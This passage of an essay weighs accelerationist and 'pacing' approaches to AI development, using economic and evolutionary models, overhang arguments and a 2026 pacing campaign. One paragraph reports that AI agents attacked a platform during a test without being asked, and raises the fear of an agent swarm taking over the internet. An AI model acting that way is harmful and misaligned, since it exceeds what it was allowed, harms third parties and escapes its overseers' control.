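*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* reviews a standard model of this situation, which Lynch and Lande (1993) and Bürger and Lynch (1995) analysed. For example, birds might raise the most chicks if they lay their eggs on one particular date, and a warming climate might move that date earlier at a constant speed, *k*, per generation. The birds' average laying date would also move earlier, but it would trail the best date by some distance, *d*.

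Two other quantities determine the lag. *G* is the genetic variance in laying dates, and *V* measures how weak selection is, so birds with a high *V* lose little by laying on the wrong day. Each generation, selection moves the average by *G* × *d*/*V*. At first the lag is small, selection is weak and the best date pulls away. As the lag grows, selection gets stronger, until the average moves exactly as fast as the best date. At that point *Gd*/*V* = *k*, which gives

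*d* = *kV*/*G*.

The lag reduces the logarithm of the population's average fitness by

*d*²/(2*V*).

If *V* = 20, *G* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.05, the lag settles at 2 and the loss at 0.1, so the birds raise about 10 percent fewer young than they would with no lag. If the climate warms twice as fast, the lag doubles to 4 but the loss quadruples to 0.4, and the birds raise about 33 percent fewer young than with no lag.

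Fisher's theorem still describes what selection does here. At a lag of 2, selection adds 0.005 to log fitness in each generation, but the movement of the best date subtracts the same amount, so the birds keep adapting without becoming any fitter.

If the climate warms too fast, the birds die out. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applies the model to real animal populations and uses a critical lag, the lag at which a population only just replaces itself. If the imaginary birds would increase by 25 percent per generation with no lag, their critical lag is about 3, and they reach it when *k* is about 0.075. So they would survive the slower warming but not the faster.

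Biologists built the model for organisms, and nobody has measured *k* or *G* for a society, so applying it to AI is only an illustration. But Verdon invited the comparison when he told Manifold that the fitness landscape can change, that how fast anyone crosses it depends on variance, and that a system that is "too stiff" will crack.

The illustration supports half of what Verdon recommends. Encouraging variety raises *G* and reduces the lag, but speeding up AI raises *k* and increases it. If both double, the lag does not change. "Accelerate or die" is therefore poor advice for the birds unless acceleration also makes them more varied. AI might do this for a society, for instance by letting small companies test ideas that only large ones could once afford to test. But Verdon would have to show that AI increases useful variety at least as fast as it changes everyone's circumstances, and he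 has not tried to show this.

In the same model, Verdon's argument about markets can turn into the argument about outrunning institutions. Suppose markets have a *G* of 0.5 and governments, which he says are under less selective pressure, have a *G* of 0.1. With *V* and *k* as before, markets trail by 2 and governments by 10. If the speed doubles, markets trail by 4 and governments by 20. The gap between them grows from 8 to 16 without anyone intending it, though markets also fall further behind.

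When the best value of a trait keeps moving, the genetic variance that adaptation requires can stay well above its usual level, according to *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation*. The lag may therefore be smaller than a fixed *G* implies, which helps Verdon's case a little. A sudden jump in the best value is more dangerous. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes it as a race between adaptation and extinction, which a population can survive only if it starts out large and the jump is not too big. Both conditions are relevant to the hope that a sharp shock will force institutions to reform.

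### If progress is inevitable, why campaign for it?

Verdon often presents progress as a law of physics. In the 2022 notes he claims that the universe favours matter that captures more energy, and says e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people have to obey thermodynamics, like gravity, whether or not they believe in it. He therefore faces the same objection as the unconditional accelerationists, that if progress is inevitable, nobody needs to campaign for it. It is also unclear why regulators would threaten it.

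He has two possible answers. One is that progress is inevitable for civilisation as a whole but not for any one part of it. Hsu described a world in which one region slows AI down and another does not, and predicted that the slow region would become irrelevant. Verdon agreed, and said that those who do not accelerate "get faded out". On this reading, e/acc is advice for countries, companies and individuals that do not want to be left behind.

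This is consistent, but it makes regulation much less alarming. If a country that regulates AI falls behind, it mainly harms itself. To make regulation a danger to everyone, Verdon has to imagine a world government that holds back the whole species until an asteroid wipes it out, and if that could happen, progress is not inevitable.

Verdon's other answer is hyperstition, the idea that some beliefs help to make themselves true. In a bank run, for example, people who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Verdon says he started e/acc to spread optimism for this reason, and that people obsessed with AI disaster make it more likely. But if beliefs can change the outcome, physics has not already determined it.

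He seems to accept this in practice. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the thermodynamic claim is only statistical, and he told Manifold that e/acc had shifted opinion enough to prevent over-regulation, adding "we won, right? At least for now". If he believes his campaign changed American policy, he must also believe that the policy could have been different. He could drop the claim of inevitability without weakening the case for markets.

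Physics also could not show that the favoured outcome is good. A reader illustrated this in a comment on beff's notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil.

### Blind faith, and the courts that markets need

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) accuse effective accelerationists of "blind faith in markets". These critics are economists and environmental researchers who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth. They argue that e/acc would leave a twenty-first-century technology to an eighteenth-century economic system and that it completely neglects the need for social innovation.

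The second charge is overstated, because Verdon wants experiments in how people govern themselves, including competing network states. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that cultures, currencies and governments should all compete. The first charge is stronger. He writes in the notes that e/acc is about "having faith" in the process of adaptation. He gives reasons for this faith, so it is not exactly blind, but he rarely says what would change his mind.

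His most specific reason concerns safety. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people and companies that use AI are, "or should be", legally responsible for the results. He expects companies that have to pay for accidents to refuse to buy unreliable AI, so developers will compete to make it reliable. He also expects independent auditors to appear without a law requiring them, because customers will want proof that the AI is reliable.

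Courts can determine whether a market favors the safer product. Suppose the safer of two diagnostic systems costs a hospital $2 million more and would prevent $10 million worth of harm to patients. If the courts make the hospital pay for half of the harm it causes, the safer system saves it $5 million in damages, so it buys that one. If judges cannot follow how the systems work and patients recover only a tenth, the safer system saves it only $1 million, so it buys the other one.

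Verdon's argument therefore depends heavily on the words "or should be". Markets also depend on public institutions for property rights, contracts and laws against fraud, without which an auditor could sell certificates to anyone who paid. If AI moved so fast that courts could no longer cope, the market safeguard would fail too.

A defender of e/acc can reply that courts differ from regulators. Judges decide one dispute at a time, after something has gone wrong, and many of them work on similar cases at once. This looks more like Verdon's search by many walkers than like an agency that writes one rule in advance for everybody. Verdon could consistently want good courts and very few regulators. Reputation also discourages mistakes, since a hospital that keeps misdiagnosing people will lose patients even if nobody sues.

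This is a good reply, and probably the best version of the e/acc position, but it has limits. A liability claim is worth no more than the company can pay, so a small developer might risk a disaster that costs far more than everything it owns. AI will also harm people who are not anyone's customers, such as the victims of a criminal who uses it to break into computers. When Fridman raised bad information and bad-faith actors, Verdon answered that free speech and free information would help people find the technologies that benefit them. That might help buyers choose, but it doesn't help the victims of a break-in.

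The reply also makes e/acc depend on the institutions it supposedly wants to leave behind, because relying on liability to make fast AI safe requires judges who can keep up with it. A lawsuit over a complicated product can take years. If AI systems change several times before the judgment, developers learn about faults in products they no longer sell.

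## The case that faster progress is safer

Verdon's case for speed rests on how well markets adapt. The best case based on safety comes from outside e/acc. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. Trammell is an economist who was then at Oxford, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee. Some of their funding came from organisations close to effective altruism.

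### Less time in danger

Their central quantity is the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. They define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−*X*). If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for a century, the cumulative risk over that century is 0.1 and the chance of surviving it is about 90 percent. If the rate stays at 0.1 percent forever, *X* is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

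In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on which technologies exist. Engineered viruses raise it and vaccines lower it. Civilisation moves through a fixed sequence of technology levels, each with its own hazard rate, and moving faster means spending less time at each level. In this model, a jump in the hazard rate during an acceleration would not mean that speed had raised the total risk, because the dangerous period would also end sooner.

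This helps to explain why other economists can seem to contradict them. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth raises the extinction hazard rate in a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce the risk. That claim concerns the danger per year, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner care about the danger over all time. They reply that if the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain with or without a burst of speed. They concede that acceleration may still shorten civilisation's life expectancy in that case, which matters to anyone alive now.

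In the model, permanent stagnation makes disaster certain, because even a small hazard rate adds up over time. If some shock returned the world to its state in 1924, the hazard rate might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repeats one of them would presumably go wrong. Aschenbrenner summed up the idea when promoting his essay *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

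The argument is much weaker against a short pause. In the paper's main simulation, today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, pausing all technology for two years would lower it by about 0.13 points. The pause is worth that loss only if it reduces the danger from AI, but even a modest reduction would be enough.

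### When the danger comes from speed

Some dangers come from the process of developing a new technology. A laboratory might create a virus that escapes, or a company might train an AI that behaves in a way nobody predicted. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and the danger from existing technology state risk. To allow for both, they let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress raised to a power *z*.

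Suppose a stage of technology lasts *T* years at normal speed and has a hazard rate of *h*. At *s* times normal speed, the hazard rate is *h* × *s*^*z* and the stage lasts *T*/*s* years, so its cumulative risk is

*hT* × *s*^(*z* − 1).

If *z* is below 1, going faster lowers the total. If *z* is above 1, going faster raises it. For a stage with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year that normally lasts ten years, doubling the speed has these effects:

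| Speed | Hazard per year | Years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| Double, *z* = 0 | 1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| Double, *z* = 1 | 2% | 5 | 9.6% |
| Double, *z* = 2 | 4% | 5 | 18.5% |

Pure state risk has a *z* of 0. The economist Charles Jones has compared risky invention to Russian roulette, in which each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous no matter how quickly the next one follows, so *z* is 1. A *z* above 1 is plausible if engineers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, because they miss some of those lessons when they build several at once.

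Real technology probably carries both kinds of risk, in which case some speed minimizes the total. Say the stage has a state risk of 0.8 percent a year and a transition risk that is 0.2 percent a year at normal speed and rises with the square of speed. The cumulative risk is 0.10 at normal speed, 0.08 at double speed, 0.10 again at four times normal speed, and 0.17 at eight times. Someone who looked only at the first doubling would recommend going much too fast.

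Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) rewrote their paper in December 2025 around this idea of a best speed. In the new abstract, they say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage adding that this rate can be finite if hurrying experiments makes them disproportionately dangerous, but still tells executives that risk "is outrun".

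Nobody knows what *z* is for AI, because researchers cannot measure the hazard rate of human extinction at two speeds of progress and compare them. People who mainly fear a world full of capable but poorly secured models will tend to choose a low *z*, and people who fear the next training run will choose a higher one.

### What the result asks of governments

So far nothing in the model explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Technology may have been making the world more dangerous for a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that accelerating would be a "blind hope" without a reason for this to change, and the reason they offer is policy.

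They imagine a planner who decides how much of its possible consumption a society gives up for safety, either by banning dangerous products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. A society with technology *A* consumes a fraction *x* of what it could, and its hazard rate is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β.

New technology makes the world more dangerous, and giving up consumption for safety makes it less so. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner starts to trade consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises for a while and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists think pollution follows the same pattern as countries get rich.

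Risk must fall quickly enough to keep cumulative risk finite. In the model, whether it does depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. Humanity has some chance of lasting if γ is above 1, but at 1 or lower catastrophe is certain even under the planner's best policy. The model uses 1.5, a conventional estimate.

The idea is older than the 2024 paper. Aschenbrenner (2020) argued, in an earlier *Existential risk and growth*, that humanity might be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this model tied danger to consumption, when technology seems the likelier cause. In the 2024 model the danger comes from technology, and the authors believe this avoids his criticism.

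Policy also changes what happens when the danger comes from speed. Once the planner is making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as *z* is below

1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the simulation's values of β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. It is higher because the planner responds to the acceleration by cutting consumption. In the stage that became almost twice as dangerous at double speed when *z* was 2, the planner cuts consumption 43 percent below what it would otherwise have been at that level of technology. The hazard rate then rises to 1.3 percent a year instead of 4 percent, and the chance of catastrophe over the five years is 6.4 percent instead of 18.5 percent.

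The planner has to do this immediately. If the response takes two years, society faces a risk of 4 percent a year for two years and 1.3 percent a year for three. The total chance of catastrophe is then 11.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent at normal speed. If the response takes one year, the faster path is still slightly safer, at 9.0 percent. In this example, a difference of about a year in legislative time therefore determines whether acceleration helps.

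It is hard to imagine any government imposing a 43 percent cut in consumption, but that figure comes from a β that the authors chose partly to make their graph clear. In an appendix they use estimates by the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would noticeably reduce existential risk. These estimates imply a β of at least 87, which makes safety very cheap. A cut of 1.6 percent would then be enough, although a two-year delay would still leave the risk at 10.6 percent. But Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophes than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. If safety is that cheap and governments still spend too little on it, they are not behaving like the planner.

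The paper includes an example of policy that cannot respond. Safety measures improve with time alone, however fast technology advances, so the hazard rate after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If *A* grows faster, like (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. This is the paper's closest analogue to a legislature that passes laws at its usual pace while AI speeds up.

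The paper's results therefore rely on policy to very different degrees:

| Result | What it assumes about policy |
|---|---|
| If danger depends only on the level of technology and cumulative risk is finite, acceleration lowers it | Nothing |
| If catastrophe is certain, a temporary acceleration does not change that | Nothing |
| Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain | Nothing, provided some danger always remains |
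| The hazard rate eventually falls even though each new technology adds danger | A planner who weighs safety against consumption well |
| Expecting faster growth makes society more careful today | The same planner, looking ahead |
| Acceleration can lower risk even when *z* is above 1 | The same planner, already making sacrifices and adjusting at once |

Someone who wants to outrun institutions can't appeal to anything in the lower half of the table. They can still appeal to the upper half, but then they have to explain why advanced technology will become safe without anyone making it safe. Protective inventions might be the reason. But the technology-only result applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up in a balanced way, and AI companies might well speed up the dangerous parts more. Supporters of defensive acceleration, who want protective technologies to come first, worry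 about this.

A main reason that growth lowers risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the view that society should never sacrifice much for safety, and say their paper does not support that view. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that to prefer faster AI on these grounds, a person must believe that AI speeds up technology across the board, that the hazard rate does not rise much more than in proportion to speed, and that policymakers trade off consumption and safety "optimally".

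Rich societies may not become careful. One commenter in a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that countries build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that this fear does not go away as they get richer. The planner in the paper's model has no rivals, but two governments racing each other might each be rich enough to want safety and still refuse to spend on it before the other does.

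### Waiting in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, gives nearly the opposite advice. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one. The new one makes productivity grow faster, but it may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to go back.

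Society learns more about whether a technology is dangerous as time passes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous and, if it is, a 50 percent chance each year that a disaster reveals it. After one year without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls to 11 percent. After two it is 6 percent, and after three it is 3 percent. A sector that could do little damage, such as advertising, might reasonably adopt the technology at once, while power grid operators might wait all three years.

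Acemoglu and Lensman's appendix expresses this as a threshold. A sector should adopt once the damage it might do is below a certain level, which rises as the danger looks less likely. Sectors cross the threshold at different times, so the best path of adoption is gradual. It is also typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up.

The argument for holding back depends mostly on irreversibility. If every sector could drop the technology as soon as it proved dangerous, there would be little reason to hold back. When some sectors cannot drop it, each of them that adopts early gives up the chance to act on later evidence.

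The model also implies, perversely from the view of e/acc's supporters, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A more productive system would do more harm if it went wrong, so the information gained by waiting is worth more.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They find that a single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred combination as a tax on machine learning with extra restrictions in particular sectors. Governments would have to know which sectors are dangerous and revise the restrictions as evidence came in, so this plan also needs institutions that can respond in time.

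The two pairs of economists differ mainly over the effect of waiting a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner already knows how dangerous each level of technology is, so waiting adds no knowledge and exposes people to existing dangers for another year. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is safe and that the year provides evidence about the new one. Both assumptions are partly true of AI. People remain at risk from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses while regulators study AI, and nobody knows the hazard rate of a model that does not exist yet.

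Their conclusions also concern different decisions. Acemoglu and Lensman study adoption, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their slides that their result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the deployment of AI once it exists. A government could accept both papers by letting laboratories invent quickly and making everyone else adopt slowly. It would then have to keep finished and very profitable products off the market, which is the power that acceleration is meant to remove in the evasion version of the strategic argument.

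Waiting alone may not reveal AI's harms. Some side effects of a drug appear only after a million people have taken it, and AI may be similar. Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption can be better because the harms come to light sooner. His argument is stronger when people can undo adoption, so it fits poorly with evasion, which works by making adoption irreversible. Successful evasion therefore strengthens Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay.

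Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, account for both learning by waiting and learning by use. They recommend a cap on how much a technology can grow in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. A company that privately learns something alarming can go slower than the cap. They prove that, in their model, no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what companies know or want. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and update it on time.

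### The overhang argument

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, offered a different safety argument for building AI early. In it, Sam Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive soon and for the later "takeoff" to more powerful systems to be slow.

A compute overhang is a stock of chips much larger than developers are using to build their best models. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year. If developers use each year's chips as they arrive, their computing power doubles three times in three years, and they have a year to study each new system. If they stop for three years while the factories keep running, an overhang builds up, and they can then build a system with eight times the computing power in one jump. They reach the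 same computing power either way, but after the pause nobody has any experience with the systems in between.

A forum essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, lists three other conditions that must hold. First, the overhang must be smaller now than it will be later, whether because of better chips, a sudden rush of investment or a moratorium on large training runs. Second, time during the takeoff must be useful enough for safety, compared with time before it, to justify giving up some of the earlier time to get more of the later. Third, whatever else people could do with a longer wait must not outweigh the benefits of a gradual takeoff. Safety researchers who expected a breakthrough in the next decade would reject the third condition.

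Altman wanted a slow takeoff, so he was not arguing for maximum speed throughout. In the same statement, he said OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI.

Developers have since done much to weaken Altman's argument. It works only if chips stay scarce until AGI arrives, and OpenAI set out to make them plentiful. The article *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out the contradiction, and its author later commented that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a figure that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would have grown about 180-fold between Altman's statement and November 2026.

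Having more chips does not always create a larger overhang, because a developer that uses every new chip for training has none in reserve. But companies also use enormous numbers of chips to serve customers, and they could switch many of these to research once AI can do it. A world with more chips could then run more artificial researchers from the first day. The argument for hurrying because chips are scarce mostly no longer applies, but there is still a good objection to pausing AI training while letting unused chips pile up.

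Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that the same growth in computing power can help a cautious developer. In his scenario, a developer's computing power quadruples every year, and it normally uses half of that power to make AI more capable. If quadrupling research computing doubles the speed of research, a developer that waits a year and then resumes with its usual half will have an overhang: it will progress twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the wait. If a rule instead limits capability research to an eighth of its computing power, the developer will follow its original path at the original speed, one year late, and can use the spare computing power for safety research.

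Gan agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that delay alone does not help. Slowing down adds months of state risk, which builds up over time, and leaves the risk of each new step unchanged. Any benefit comes from what safety researchers do with the extra time. Using forecasters' judgments rather than measurements, Gan estimates a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The estimate falls to 8 percent if the developer puts safety research first and then follows its original development path with a delay of up to a year. This assumes that safety research is close to the minimum productivity needed to meet both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Under this plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

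Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 8 percent figure may be far too optimistic. The plan also depends on inspectors who can tell whether a chip is being used for safety research or to develop a more capable model, and who have the authority to act on what they find.

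## The case for pacing AI to what institutions can handle

Supporters of pacing doubt that the inspectors in Gan's plan, or anyone else in government, could keep up if companies improve AI as fast as they can, so they want the option of slowing development. They agree with Land that deliberation takes time and that the time is running out, but unlike him, they think people can regain some of it.

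### A century of progress in ten years

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They think institutions would fall behind at that pace.

Their estimate begins with how much research people and AI can do. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Each year, running an AI model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power as the year before, and developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models. They can therefore run about 25 times as many AI researchers. If humans and AI each contribute 100 units of research in one year, then the next year humans contribute at most 105 and AI contributes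 2,500, so the total grows about 13-fold.

Technology would not necessarily advance 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Their figures also depend on the trends of early 2025 continuing until AI matches human researchers and beyond that point.

To show how such speed would affect decisions, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the administration would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

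Faster technological change causes trouble when people don't speed up with it. If they also thought and met ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, for example by summarising a thousand pages of evidence for a committee in a minute. But the members would still have to understand the summary, argue about it and wait for the day of the vote, and these steps would limit how quickly they could decide.

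MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for rapid progress before it starts, for instance by building AI tools for collective decisions and removing the bureaucracy that keeps governments from using AI. They do not conclude that AI should slow down, and they say they are not arguing that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. Many people inside the AI companies share the worry and also want to be able to change the speed of AI development.

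### What the pacing campaign asks for

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of companies that build the most capable AI models signed an open letter, which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces in full. They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

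The letter later drew more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan's analysis for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They support "low-regret" preparations, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. The case for such preparations is the letter's most persuasive point. If the tools take two years to build and the danger becomes clear only six months ahead, governments have to start building before they know whether they will need them.

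In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his proposal for binding regulation, with the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

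By September, Amodei also wanted to change the pace of AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

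He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

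Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He mainly wants the time for safety research, though he says society also needs it for public deliberation. He concedes that slowing down made little sense when the Future of Life Institute called for it in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then.

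According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the Anthropic CEO's call to slow down. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk's support was weaker than it looked. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would give the public more time before a release, but capabilities would keep growing at the same speed inside the companies.

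By early December the campaign had produced mostly voluntary measures. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps in an accord with AI companies. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei considers this a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption, in which a national rule would bar states from making their own.

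For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic began with a 14-day wait as an experiment and put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

These delays would buy very little time for institutions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate them:

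| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues during the delay. All these figures are medians of wide ranges from a model of events that have not happened. But even if they are several times too low, the legal waiting period would not give a legislature the two years it might need to pass another law. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and pacing would probably depend on that power.

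### How to slow AI down

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody yet knows what pacing AI would mean in practice. He describes three methods: limiting the resources that go into AI development, requiring developers to pass safety tests before they continue, and capping the rate of progress directly.

Under the first method, which Leicht calls input limits, a government might cap the computing power a company uses for research while letting it serve as many customers as it likes. Computing power is easy to measure, but Leicht thinks companies could easily game the limits. A company might describe work on a stronger model as safety research.

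Better algorithms would also weaken a cap. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms make each unit of computing power about three times as effective. If a government froze computing power, better algorithms alone would still double its effect about every eight months. The cap would also slow progress in algorithms somewhat, because researchers need computing power to test new ones. This is one reason to limit research computing as well as the size of the largest training runs.

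Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they go further. Before training a model's successor, they might have to show that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, good regulators could use judgments about whether a developer has met the standard to reward companies for choosing safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient. But the judgments are subjective, so incompetent or malicious officials could do a lot of damage with them. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature. And safety gates do not necessarily slow AI, since a company that passes every test quickly can go as fast as before.

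Speed limits, which cap how much AI can progress in a given time, fit the idea of pacing best, but they require a way to measure progress. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because elapsed time is easy to measure. Regulators would still have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it, and a company might split one large improvement into several small ones that each escape the rule.

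Leicht would use all three methods in sequence. He expects governments to try pacing eventually, and fears that without a workable plan they will shut down a lab or two, or ban new models. He also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation, because a government could slow AI without dictating how companies make it safe. It might then need fewer safety rules, since defenders and lawmakers would have more time to react.

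### Positions between the poles

Even an accelerationist might support pacing. The military saying behind Rao's slogan means that people who hurry lose more time to mistakes than they save. Leicht gives a political reason. The worst outcome for a techno-optimist is a crackdown that comes close to nationalising AI, and he thinks politicians are most likely to order one if AI moves so fast that it frightens them.

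Whether this argument should persuade an accelerationist depends on how likely a crackdown is. In a simple example, AI developed at full speed makes six years of progress in the next six years, or only two if a crackdown stops it for the last four. Pacing holds AI to two-thirds of full speed but prevents the crackdown, so it guarantees four years of progress. Pacing therefore yields more progress on average only if the crackdown is more likely than not. An accelerationist who expects pacing rules to tighten over time would accept them only if the crackdown were even more likely than that.

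Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, would change which technologies advance first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes it as a way to avoid a closed, centralised future. Suppose a new model lets criminals find a flaw in hospital software within a week, while hospitals take three months to repair one. Under pacing, the developer might hold the model back for three months. A supporter of d/acc would instead work on software that repairs itself within a day, so the hospital is safe whether or not a regulator acts.

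D/acc keeps much of what attracts people to e/acc, including invention and a wide spread of power, and it depends little on legislatures. Its weakness is that attackers and defenders can often use the same AI to find flaws. Markets also tend to provide too little protection that mostly benefits people other than the buyer, such as cleaner air in public buildings during an epidemic.

Winter and Bullock would speed up government instead. They want governments to prepare to regulate AI, rather than leave it to the market or impose strict rules before anyone understands the risks. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, and write definitions that officials can update without a new law. This would cost taxpayers money but place a negligible burden on AI companies. Winter and Bullock call the approach "radical optionality"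 because it keeps many options open. Governments would have to start early, because competent agencies take years to build.

Helping governments respond faster could substitute for slowing AI. In the earlier example, AI doubled in capability every six months, so it became 16 times as capable during a two-year lag. If it doubled once a year instead, it would become 4 times as capable. Cutting the lag to one year would also reduce the factor to 4, without delaying any medical discoveries.

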